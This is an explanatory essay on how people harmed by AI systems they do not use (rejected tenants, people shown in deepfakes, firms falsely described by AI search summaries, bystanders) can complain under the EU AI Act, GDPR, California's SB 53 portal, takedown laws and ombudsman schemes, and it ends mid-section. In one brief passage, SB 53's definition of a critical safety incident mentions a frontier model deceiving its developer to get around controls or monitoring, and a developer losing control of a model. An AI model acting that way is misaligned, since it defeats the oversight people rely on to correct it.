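# Complaint channels for people harmed by AI systems they do not use

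## Who is harmed by AI without using it, and what a complaint can do

A complaint channel is a way to tell an organisation, or a body that oversees it, that something has gone wrong, and to get an answer. Banks, telephone companies and hospitals have run such channels for decades, mostly assuming that the person complaining is a customer or a patient. That assumption fits AI systems poorly because they can harm people who don't use them. For example, when a landlord buys a tenant-screening service, a prospective tenant may lose a home because of its output.

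A *non-user* is a person or firm affected by an AI system that neither operates it nor holds an account for it with its provider. An account for another of the company's services does not count, so a publisher that keeps its e-mail with Google is still a non-user of the summary that Google's search engine writes about it. The *developer* (the "provider" in the EU's AI Act) builds the AI model or system, and the *deployer*, such as a bank, a landlord or a public agency, puts it to use. Google is both when it summarises search results. In housing and hiring they are usually separate companies, so a complaint can easily go to the wrong one.

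### Three kinds of non-user, and four cases

A *decision subject* is a non-user about whom an AI system makes or informs a decision, such as a tenant whom a screening tool rejects. In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo, who lived in a Connecticut apartment building, asked for a larger flat so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a traumatic brain injury, could live with her. The management company, WinnResidential, ran his name through CoreLogic's screening tool CrimSAFE, which returned the words "Record(s) Found". WinnResidential then refused him over a pending shoplifting charge. Almost ten years later, in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal, because the landlord sets the criteria and makes the decision.

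CrimSAFE is at most a simple form of AI. It filters criminal records by type of offence, severity and age, on settings the landlord chooses. But a rejected tenant cannot tell how sophisticated the software was, so a channel that took only complaints about "real" AI would require tenants to know something they can't see. In a similar dispute in Washington, D.C., NACA, an association of consumer advocates, alleges that the screening firm RentGrow uses AI without the safeguards that accurate reports require. EPIC, a privacy group that represents NACA, reports in *Judge Says DC Consumer Protection Law May Hold Tenant Screening Company Liable* (2025) that a judge let the suit go forward in November 2025. Job applicants are decision subjects too. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, reports on a man who says Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before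 any employer had considered him.

The *person depicted or described* in AI output can be harmed without anyone making a decision about them. Two of the four cases belong here. The first is the person in a sexual deepfake, a fabricated image or video that puts a real person into a sexual scene. This case represents a type rather than a single event. Somebody takes an ordinary photograph from a social media page, uses an image tool to turn it into a nude, and the picture spreads through a school or an office before the person in it finds out. The second is the American activist Robby Starbuck, who is suing Google because, he says, its chatbot produced false claims that he had committed sexual assault. A Delaware court has allowed the suit to proceed, according to *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents.

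The other is a firm that an AI search summary describes falsely. In January 2026 two Munich publishing companies found that Google's "AI Overview", the generated text above the search results, tied them to scams and subscription traps. The system had confused them with disreputable companies. On 28 May the Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making most of the claims (LG München I, 2026). The ruling is not final, and Google has said it will appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

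The last type of harmed person is the *bystander*, who is near the system when it acts, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless car. A record from July 2026 describes a similar case, though the injured person was a cyclist and the driverless car may not have been at fault. According to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a Waymo vehicle in Miami Beach had slowed to a stop when another car, making a U-turn, struck the cyclist and threw the bicycle against the front of the Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. This account comes from Waymo, and the street and exact date are redacted. A cyclist who remembered the crash differently would have to dispute the account of a company that has the sensor data.

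### Why non-users are hard to hear

A wronged customer has a number to call, terms to cite and the option of leaving. Arroyo had none of these with CoreLogic, whose customer was her landlord. When she asked for her son's file, CoreLogic told her it needed a power of attorney, which he lacked the capacity to give. Some months later it agreed to accept her court certificate of conservatorship if the seal was visible, but her copy did not show one. She learned of the shoplifting charge from the landlord in December 2016, eight months after the landlord turned her son down. The Second Circuit sided with CoreLogic on the paperwork, and that position has some merit, because a firm that gave criminal records to anyone claiming to be a relative would also do harm. Still, a non-user has no account to log in to, so they must prove their identity from scratch.

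Evidence is the next difficulty. Dillon Forst, a rental applicant in San Diego County with eight years' experience as a licensed mortgage banker, described in CalMatters' *People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent* (2026) how his income verification stayed stuck after he had an approval e-mail and signed lease documents. An employee acknowledged a calculation error. Forst could redo the calculation from his own papers, but he could not inspect the software or find out who could correct it. It is unclear from his account whether AI played any part in the mistake. Many complaints from non-users will probably also describe a wrong number, a refusal that makes no sense, and a suspicion that a computer was responsible.

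Some people do not know there is anything to complain about. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. It learned only by asking them that Google search results said it had settled a case with the state attorney general over deceptive sales. No such case existed. Google's search box also suggested the settlement to anyone who typed the company's name. The Munich publishers had the same trouble with suggested searches. Customers looking up either firm would see the accusation, but the firm would not see it unless it thought to search. Dave Fanning, an Irish broadcaster, found out from people who contacted him that an AI-written article had put his photograph under a headline about a sexual misconduct trial. Tenants may never hear the name of the firm that screened them;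 John Davisson of EPIC spoke of losing a home because of "a company you've never heard of".

Nor can a non-user leave. Starbuck can close every account he has and a chatbot can go on describing him.

These obstacles also distort what we know about the problem. Nearly every event above came to light because somebody sued or because a regulator required a company to report it. Wolf River has a general counsel and could value its cancelled contracts at $388,000, but a fifteen-year-old shown in a deepfake has no lawyer on staff and no lost contracts to count. The documented cases therefore overrepresent people and firms with money, lawyers or a public name.

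### Complaints, incident reports, lawsuits and disclosures

A *complaint* is a statement by or for an affected person that something went wrong, made to get a response. An *incident report* records a harmful or nearly harmful event so that others can learn from it, and the reporter is not promised a remedy. The Munich affair led to both, and to a lawsuit, so it illustrates the differences.

The publishers' lawyers first complained to Google in a letter on 2 February 2026, which they also sent by e-mail. Google replied the same day that it could not process the objection at that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. The publishers told the court that a search on 10 February still brought up a text that was similar in its main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The wording later changed, and one version warned readers not to confuse the publisher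 with a dubious company.

In court, Google argued that the complaint was inadequate because it did not make a violation obvious at first sight. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* why this was a serious defence: German law holds an ordinary search engine responsible for other people's pages only once someone has notified it of a manifest infringement. Under that rule, a complainant can lose the case because the complaint was poorly written. The Munich court treated the overview as Google's own statement, so the company's responsibility did not depend on how well the publishers had filled in a form. The lawsuit also led to an order with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach, which no complaint form can produce.

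The incident report followed on 10 June, four months after the publishers first complained. *German Court Holds Google Liable for Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), another entry in the OECD monitor, classes the event as an AI incident because harm had actually occurred. It offers the publishers nothing. Companies also file incident reports. Waymo reported the Miami Beach collision under a standing order from the US road-safety regulator, and its report does not depend on the cyclist saying anything.

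In an *employee's disclosure*, or whistleblowing, someone who works for the developer or deployer tells a regulator, a journalist or the public what they have seen there. Such a person may have logs and test results but has usually not suffered the harm. Complainants have, but they can seldom explain it, so the two kinds of evidence would be much more useful together.

A complaint could go to an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. An *ombudsman* is an independent body that resolves complaints without a court, usually free to the complainant. Unlike a court, it normally gathers evidence itself, does not expect either side to bring a lawyer, and can often consider whether the company acted fairly as well as lawfully. Some ombudsmen can make decisions that bind the company, while others can only make recommendations. A regulator supervises a whole industry. It can open investigations without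 a complaint and impose fines, but in many fields it may use an individual's complaint as information without ever deciding who was right. A court does decide, and its decision is enforceable, but someone must first be willing to sue and able to afford it.

Arroyo's case gives some idea of how much faster a complaint can be than a lawsuit, though she went to a state human rights commission, not an ombudsman. In June 2017, ten days after the hearing on her complaint about the landlord, WinnResidential let Mikhail move in. Her federal suit against CoreLogic began in April 2018 and ended in February 2026 with CoreLogic not liable on any claim.

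### Remedy for one person, warning for everyone

Ombudsman schemes generally say they have two jobs. The first is *remedy*, which means giving the person who complained an independent answer and, if they were right, a correction, an apology or money. The second is *warning*, which means using complaints to find a *systemic issue*, a fault likely to affect many people besides the complainant. *AI, Small Voices and Access to Justice*, an article from one such scheme, presents the two jobs as naturally compatible because a single complaint can expose a failing that affects thousands.

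A complaint can often both provide a remedy for the person harmed and help others learn what went wrong. But these aims can conflict, as they did in Starbuck's earlier dispute with Meta. In April 2025 he sued Meta because its AI had placed him at the US Capitol riot of January 2021, when he was at home in Tennessee. Meta settled in August without formally responding to the complaint, took him on as an adviser on its AI, and declined to disclose the other terms. This may have been an excellent remedy for Starbuck, but other people whom the same model had described falsely got a company statement about "tremendous strides" in accuracy, and no public finding about what had gone wrong or how many of them there were. Nina Brown, a media law professor at Syracuse University quoted by The Star, expects companies to settle whenever they look vulnerable. If she is right, the complaints that others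 could learn the most from are the most likely to disappear from public view. Judging a complaint channel by how quickly it settles cases would make this worse.

The complainant may also want the case kept quiet. Publishing the details of a deepfake case could help others recognise the tool that made the image, but the person shown may want the image removed and their name withheld.

Some settlements help both the person who complained and others who never heard of the case. A tenant named Louis sued SafeRent, a screening firm that scores rental applicants, and the settlement barred SafeRent from showing the score in certain reports, including those on applicants with housing vouchers, according to Fortune (2024). This took a lawsuit supported by the US Justice Department, which is more than most complainants can manage.

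Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, sorted the responses to 1,060 incidents from a public repository of AI harms. The most common response, in 51% of incidents, was a communication from the organisation responsible. Reform, meaning a change to prevent a repeat, followed in 28%. Some form of remedy followed in 15%, and compensation came up in 6%. These figures are rough because a language model did most of the sorting, with 87% accuracy on actions when checked against human coders, and because the repository relies largely on news reports, so it misses private settlements. Still, reform was more common than remedy, which suggests that a fault can be fixed while the people it harmed get nothing, the reverse of what happened with Starbuck and Meta.

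### The chain from harm to repair

For a complaint to do both jobs, six things have to happen, and each can fail separately.

1. **The person notices.** Wolf River needed its departing customers to explain.

2. **The person complains.** The share of harmed people who do so is the *reporting rate*, and it depends partly on whether anyone is there to listen. Private fair housing groups and the US Justice Department handled 20,805 housing discrimination complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) warns against reading this as less discrimination, and notes that attempts to cut off funding had forced some of the groups to close for a time and most to cut services.

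3. **A body accepts the complaint.** The right to have a complaint considered by a given body is *standing*. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center, which had helped Arroyo and joined her suit, turned out not to have it in federal court.

4. **Someone examines the case.** Complaints that wait longer than the time a scheme sets for acting on them form its *backlog*.

5. **Someone groups the case with others.** The aim is a *signal*, a pattern in complaints that is unlikely to be chance and justifies an investigation. Arroyo's request was the first CoreLogic had ever had for the file of a person under conservatorship, so there was nothing to group it with.

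6. **Someone able to fix the fault hears of it.** The time from the first harm to the moment such a person recognises the fault is the *detection delay*.

A break early in the chain limits remedy much more than warning. Suppose a faulty screening tool wrongly rejects 1,000 tenants and one in a hundred complains. Then 990 people get no remedy, but ten complaints may be enough to reveal the fault if they reach the same office and someone there notices that they concern the same tool. If each complaint goes to a different landlord, nobody sees a pattern.

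A single failure at the sixth link can stop every warning, and it may be hard to say who should have been told. In its answer to Arroyo's complaint, WinnResidential said it did not know the facts behind the criminal record findings, because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic maintained that the landlord made the decision.

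## Where a non-user can complain today

As of late 2026, a non-user can complain under AI law, data protection law or laws on intimate images, or can write to the company that built the system. Most of these routes help in only one or two of the four cases, and several do not guarantee the complainant an answer. Many countries offer less. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that only 28 had independent oversight bodies for AI.

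### The right to complain under the EU's AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act has the broadest rule on who can complain. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the relevant *market surveillance authority*, a public body that checks whether products on the market follow the rules. The complainant does not have to be a customer or even the person harmed.

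Once someone complains under Article 85, the authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision and handle it under its own procedures. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole Act, contains no deadline for answering an Article 85 complaint, no duty to decide the individual case and no compensation for the complainant.

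*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) pointed out that the European Commission's original draft gave people affected by AI no right to complain to these authorities, although data protection law gave them one. General product law already obliged the authorities to have some procedure for complaints, but they could treat a complaint like any other piece of information. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this a serious gap because complaints had produced much of the EU's case law against powerful technology firms at times when regulators were reluctant to act. Article 85 partly meets their objection by letting people complain, but it refers back to the same product law and gives them no new way to challenge an authority that does nothing.

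It also leaves each country to design its own procedure. Sacchetto and Carrer, in *Ensuring rights in the age of AI*, a paper on Italy, warn that protection could depend on where a person lives. They want a standard national procedure with an investigation stage and a right of appeal. Denmark had not even chosen an authority. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and four days later B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Danes still had no national route for complaints.

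### The AI Office and its complaints tool

Some complaints go to Brussels instead. In July 2026, a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act and made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, solely responsible for two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, like those behind the main chatbots) when the same company or group made both the model and the system. The second is AI inside very large online platforms and search engines, which include Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Google Search and Bing, according to the trade news site PPC Land. National authorities remain responsible for all other systems and for some exceptions, such as certain systems that banks or police forces provide. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the change in its recitals as a matter of coherence, since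 the Commission already supervises both the models and the big platforms.

That arrangement makes sense for regulators, but it is hard on complainants. Suppose a landlord in Lyon pastes rental applications into a chatbot and asks it to rank them. A complaint about the chatbot's maker belongs with the AI Office if that company also built the model. A complaint about the landlord belongs with a French authority, because the Office supervises a deployer only when the deployer is also the provider or part of the same group. If the landlord had instead bought a screening service that runs on another company's model, both complaints would normally go to national authorities. A rejected applicant is unlikely to know which kind of system the landlord used.

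The European Commission offers an online form for complaints that belong with the Office. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, confirms that affected individuals and public interest organisations can use the form and need no professional link to the company. They can write in any official EU language. They must give their name and contact details, the country where the incident occurred, and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. The form does not cover breaches of other EU laws or of national law, so complainants must connect what went wrong to a rule in the AI Act.

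After that the complainant receives a reference number, and the Office tells them if the complaint is outside its remit. It may pass the complaint to a national authority, or to a body that protects fundamental rights, but only if the complainant has agreed. This protects people who do not want their details shared, but someone who picked the wrong office and withheld consent has to start again. When a national authority refers a case to the Office, the Office must tell it within four months whether it will use its powers, and keep it informed if it does. Osborne Clarke's text contains no equivalent duties to complainants.

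The need to give a name may put some people off. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a company facing a decision against it has a right to see the Office's file, apart from confidential information and internal documents. It is not yet clear how much a company could learn about a complainant from the file. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports on a draft procedure under which platform and model operators would see the file only through outside advisers. There is an anonymous route, but it is for insiders, not for someone like a tenant who fears a landlord's reaction. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the people it serves.

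If the Office takes up a complaint, it can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to explain its system. A complaint is enough for it to do this, even before it opens a formal investigation. It can also order changes and impose fines, which for most infringements can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, or it may accept binding commitments from the company and close the case. It must publish these decisions and name the parties. The fines go into the EU budget. A complaint could therefore change a product for everyone in Europe without the person who made it receiving any money or an apology.

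The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures for complaints received, so nobody outside can tell whether people are using it.

### What an AI Act complaint can be about in December 2026

A complaint under Article 85 must concern a breach of the Act, and some of the duties that matter most to non-users do not apply yet. The Act puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that filter job applications. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU said this was because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until December 2027, a job applicant rejected by hiring software therefore has a right to complain, but very few of the Act's rules apply to that software.

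It is uncertain whether the duties will ever help tenants. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, which should cover some tenant scores. A criminal-record filter like CrimSAFE does not clearly fit any high-risk category. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

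Article 86 has the same problem. It gives a person the right to a clear explanation from the deployer when a listed high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly affected them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is what Arroyo spent months trying to get. The article has applied since August 2026, but the provisions that classify these systems as high-risk only apply from December 2027. A landlord or employer could therefore argue that it owes no explanation until then.

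People shown in sexual deepfakes are better placed as of this week. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the start of a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. A provider breaks the ban if it markets a tool made for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its tool and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban often does not cover the person who made the image, because the Act does not count someone acting in a purely personal capacity as a deployer. A teenager whose classmate made the image could therefore complain about the tool, if she knew which one it was. To deal with the classmate, she would need national remedies or criminal law, which the ban leaves unchanged.

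For the Munich publishers, the AI Office is clearly the right body, because Google's AI Overview is part of a very large search engine. But the Act's accuracy requirement covers only high-risk systems, and search summaries are not on the list. The publishers could complain if Google failed to meet its transparency duties, but they could not easily bring their actual complaint, that the summary was false.

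A cyclist or pedestrian hit by a driverless car cannot complain under Article 85. Only a few of the Act's articles, not including Article 85, apply to high-risk AI in motor vehicles, and the Act leaves the rest to vehicle safety law.

### Data protection complaints

For an individual in the EU, the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is often more useful. It covers almost any organisation that handles information about identifiable people, whether or not they are its customers. Sacchetto and Carrer treat it as the model for AI complaints because it combines a detailed complaint procedure, rights that people can exercise directly, and compensation through the courts.

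The person usually starts by writing to the company to ask for a copy of the data, a correction or deletion. The company normally has a month to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the person can complain free of charge to the data protection authority where they live or work, or where the breach took place. The authority can order a correction, stop the processing or impose a fine. If it has not reported on progress or the outcome within three months, the complainant can take the authority to court, a remedy with no equivalent in the AI Act.

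One such complaint did much to solve the problem that defeated Arroyo, in which a landlord and a screening company each blamed the other. A person in Germany who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency Schufa how it had calculated their score. Schufa gave only a general outline and said that the lender made the decision. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act, the complainant sued, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The scoring company then has to meet the GDPR's rules on such decisions, which include a person's right to contest the result. The same reasoning would probably apply to a tenant score that landlords follow almost automatically. It would help less if a landlord considered the score but made their own decision.

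The GDPR has two large gaps for non-users. First, it protects people, not companies, so the Munich publishers could not have relied on it. Second, errors in a language model are harder to correct than errors in a database. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to the country's data protection authority because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It could block answers that mentioned the person's name, but this would also have blocked everything true about them.

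The United States has no general federal law of this kind.

### California's portal for critical safety incidents

California does have a portal where a member of the public can report on a frontier AI model, meaning one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power. The state's law on such models, SB 53, required the Governor's Office of Emergency Services to set it up, and the office's page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, invites both the public and developers to submit reports in confidence. They may report only a *critical safety incident*, which SB 53 defines as one of four things:

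- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- harm results because a *catastrophic risk* has come true;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

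A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

None of the four cases comes close to qualifying. A screening tool that wrongly rejected 100,000 tenants would not qualify either, because losing a flat is not death, injury or damage to property. The limit is deliberate. The legislature wanted early notice of disasters, and a portal full of tenancy disputes might make that harder. But the description "open to the public" is misleading for almost anyone an AI system has harmed.

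The information required in a report is a further obstacle. According to the law's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, a short plain statement of what happened, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. An outsider could provide the first two, but the last two in practice require someone who works at the company.

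The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. It has no duty to reply or offer a remedy, so the portal takes incident reports rather than complaints. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. No official count exists yet, because the office doesn't have to produce an annual summary with anonymised figures until 1 January 2027. That summary will cover only incidents the office has reviewed, so it may leave out reports from the public that the office never opened.

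### Getting an intimate image taken down

Under the US Take It Down Act, someone shown in a sexual deepfake can ask a platform to remove it, even if they don't use that platform. The Act became law in May 2025, and since 19 May 2026 it has required online platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, expressly including realistic ones made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, must sign the request, say where the image is, state in good faith that the person depicted did not consent, and give contact details. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and delete identical copies.

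The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against a platform that ignores valid requests, but the Act does not let the person depicted sue the platform for failing to remove the image. The removal duty does not cover e-mail services or sites that mainly publish material they choose themselves. Before the Act passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that 48 hours is too short to check a request, so platforms will delete lawful pictures to be safe. That seems a fair worry, especially as the Act has no real penalty for false requests. I still expect most people in these images would accept the loss of some lawful pictures in exchange for fast removal.

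In Australia, a person shown in an intimate image, real or fabricated, can report it to the eSafety Commissioner without contacting the platform first. The Commissioner can order the platform, its hosting company or the person who posted the image to remove it, normally within 24 hours, and can ask a court to fine those who refuse. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of prominent Australian women. These fines, like EU fines, go to the state.

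eSafety also publishes figures, which is unusual among these routes. It received about 9,000 reports of image-based abuse in the year to June 2023, more than twice as many as the year before, though sexual extortion accounted for much of the rise. In June 2025 it said that reports of digitally altered intimate images of under-18s had more than doubled over 18 months, compared with the total for the previous seven years. Four in five concerned girls or women. These numbers can't show how much of the increase is new abuse and how much is people learning that eSafety exists. The Take It Down Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, so there may never be a comparable American figure.

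Neither scheme does much about the tool that made the picture. A removal request applies to a specific web address, so the tool can still produce more images. The EU's new ban can apply to the tool but does not remove the existing image.

### Forms that AI companies offer

The most direct route is to write to the developer, and at least one developer has a form for this because a regulator insisted on it. In April 2023 Italy's data protection authority, which had temporarily blocked ChatGPT, told OpenAI to give people, including non-users, a way to have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI introduced an erasure process and an online form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, but said it could not yet correct inaccuracies.

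A person who fills in such a form usually has to show the developer what its system produced. That is hard for a non-user who heard of a false statement second-hand, because the chatbot may not give the same answer again. The developer also decides the outcome, and if it refuses, the person has to find a regulator or a lawyer. Google had a form, but the Munich publishers still went to court.

Copyright owners have a firmer promise than people defamed by a chatbot. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, commits companies that sign its copyright chapter to name a contact point and accept electronic complaints from rightsholders. These companies must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or repeats an earlier one. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.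 The contact point covers only the code's copyright commitments, so a novelist could use it to object to how a company collected her books but not to a chatbot's false claim that she plagiarised them.

If the company dismisses her complaint, the AI Office's forms will not help much. The general complaints tool excludes the duties of model makers, including the duty to have a copyright policy. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* covers that duty but is open only to companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model.

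### The four cases

The table supposes that each case happened somewhere the route is open, which is generous, since nobody can use all of them at once.

| Route | Rejected tenant | Person in a sexual deepfake | Firm in a false search summary | Bystander hit by a driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act complaint (EU) | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and may not cover criminal-record filters | Can lead to action against the tool, but does not remove the image | Right office, but no clear rule against a false summary | Article 85 does not apply to high-risk AI in cars |
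| Data protection complaint (EU) | Strong if the landlord relied heavily on a score, weaker if not | Available against companies that handle the image, but too slow to stop it spreading | Closed, because the law protects people and not firms | May obtain footage of the bystander, but does not settle who was at fault |
| California portal | Closed: no death, injury or property damage | Closed: not a critical safety incident | Closed: not a critical safety incident | Closed: an ordinary collision does not meet the definition |
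| Image-removal schemes | Not relevant | Fast on covered platforms, but misses e-mail and leaves the tool available | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Company's own form | Landlord and screening firm can each point to the other | Platform may delete the post, but copies elsewhere remain | Google changed the wording, but only after similar claims had reappeared | The company judges its own crash and holds the sensor data |

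## Deciding who may complain

Anyone setting up a complaint channel for non-users must decide which non-users may complain. Existing schemes, all built for other purposes, decide who may complain in three ways. The UK's financial ombudsman accepts complaints from people whose relationship with the business is on a set list. Australia's telecoms ombudsman accepts complaints from customers and one specified group of non-customers. The National Health Service (NHS) in England accepts complaints from anyone affected by its decisions.

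### A closed list of relationships

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, decides who can use the Financial Ombudsman Service. Under the FCA's *DISP 2.7 Is the complainant eligible?*, a complainant must be a consumer, a guarantor or an organisation below a certain size, such as a charity with an income under £6.5 million a year. The complaint must also arise from one of the 27 relationships in rule DISP 2.7.6R.

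Many of the 27 do not involve being a customer. A person can complain about a credit reference agency that holds information on their finances, or about a debt collector that pursues them, even if the collector was never a party to the loan. Someone tricked by a fraudster into sending money can complain about the fraudster's bank. Under a separate rule, people can complain that a firm has wrongly identified them as "politically exposed", meaning that they hold a prominent public position and need closer checks against corruption. Many decision subjects similarly want to dispute a label that a company has put on them.

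A list of who may complain leaves out people its drafters did not think of, and sometimes it excludes people deliberately. Suppose a careless driver hits a cyclist, and the driver's insurer then mishandles the cyclist's claim. The FCA's list includes people who have taken over a policyholder's right to claim, but it expressly excludes rights under the 2002 regulations that let road accident victims sue the other driver's insurer directly. The cyclist can therefore take the insurer to court but not to the free ombudsman. One possible reason is that the ombudsman would often have to decide who caused the crash, which courts are used to doing. But the exclusion leaves little recourse for people whose claims are too small to be worth a lawsuit.

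A list of who may complain is attractive mainly because people can look up whether they are on it, but in practice this can be hard. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner, who reviews complaints about the FCA, describes an example in *Final report by the Complaints Commissioner* (2026). A man died owing money on a credit card, and the card company and its debt collector pursued his child, who had held power of attorney for him. The ombudsman service refused to look at the collector's conduct because the two other executors of the father's will had not agreed to the complaint.

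In March 2025 the complainant asked the FCA which rule required all the executors to agree. Several FCA supervisors could not find one and suggested asking the ombudsman service. The complainant also asked the Treasury, which referred them back to the FCA. In November the FCA identified the rule as DISP 2.7.2R, which is separate from the list of relationships. It allows a person "authorised by law" to complain on behalf of someone who has died. Probate law determines who has that authority, and it normally requires executors to act together.

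The Commissioner did not uphold the complaint about the FCA, though the FCA's explanations could have been clearer. By then the complainant had explained that the debt collector was pursuing them personally and not as an executor. The list of people who may complain includes those from whom a firm tries to recover a credit debt, so the complainant may never have needed the other executors' consent, but that is for the ombudsman service to decide. After almost a year, nobody had examined what the debt collector did.

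Any list of relationships risks this kind of confusion, because the same person with the same grievance can be eligible or ineligible depending on the capacity in which they complain. The Commissioner described another executor who had personally suffered distress from a firm's poor service but had no route for complaint, because executors do not count as consumers. The FCA said it could do nothing about this.

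### A named group of outsiders

Since 1997, Australian owners of telecoms networks, known as carriers, have had the power to install certain "low-impact" equipment on land without the landowner's consent. The landowner may have no contract with the carrier, so the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman (TIO) hears complaints from owners and occupiers of land as well as from customers.

ACCAN's *Proposed amendments to Terms of Reference 2024* (2024), a submission from Australia's main telecoms consumer body, quotes the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman's proposed amendment to the rule. The amended rule would let occupiers complain about damage to their property, a bill or debt that a carrier claims from them, unsafe equipment, and breaches of the laws or agreements on access to their land. ACCAN wanted the rule to mention carriers' behaviour more generally, because an occupier may not know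 whether a carrier has broken the law until someone investigates. People who use the European Commission's AI complaint form may also not know whether the law has been broken.

Occupiers can also object before any harm occurs. A carrier must normally give at least ten business days' notice of its plans, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Improving the telecommunications powers and immunities framework* (2020). *Complain about a telco's work on your property*, a guide from the telecoms regulator ACMA, tells owners to send the carrier a written objection at least five business days before the work starts. If the two sides cannot agree, the owner can ask the carrier to refer the dispute to the TIO.

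Some people with a right to object could not use it. The Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman's *TIO submission to the Department* (2020) describes two small landowners, whose names it changed. Leilani received a notice in August 2019, did not understand it, and contacted the TIO in November, after the time for objecting had passed. The TIO could not consider her objection because the carrier had not referred it. Guido told the carrier that he did not agree to the work. The carrier replied that he had not raised a valid ground, but did not explain how to object. When the carrier later tried to refer the dispute, the TIO had to refuse because Guido had not asked for the referral. Carriers can now refer objections without the landowner's request if they have first made reasonable efforts in good faith to resolve them (Australian Government, *Explanatory Statement to the Telecommunications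 Code of Practice 2021*, 2021).

The TIO does not appear to publish the number of complaints from occupiers. Johnson (2025), in *Still too many struggling with mobile phone services, bills*, reported that the TIO received 57,592 complaints in the year to June 2025, 89% from residential consumers and 11% from small businesses. That split does not count occupiers separately, so it is impossible to tell whether they are a few dozen people or several thousand.

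Naming a group lets a scheme design a procedure with notices and deadlines that suit it. But someone still has to tell the people in the group that they can complain. In 2024 the TIO proposed that telecoms companies should take reasonable steps to inform occupiers, as well as consumers, about how to complain. The Internet Association of Australia's *Proposed amendments to the TIO Terms of Reference* (2024) objected that this would create a duty beyond the legislation and confuse everyone. Telecoms companies may not be telling their own customers either. The TIO found that fewer than a quarter of complainants said their provider had told them about the TIO. The Communications Alliance's *Proposed changes to the TIO Terms of Reference (ToR), 2024* (2024) disputed what this proves, because it relies on complainants' memories and many of them contact the TIO before contacting their provider.

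Other schemes can copy the method. In December 2024 the Energy & Water Ombudsman NSW (EWON) began to hear complaints about renewable energy projects. EWON's *Renewable Energy Infrastructure Impact Report* describes this as the first free and independent service for landholders and community members. "Community members" is a much looser category than "occupiers", and a scheme that keeps adding such groups will end up with something close to a general test of who may complain.

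### Anyone affected

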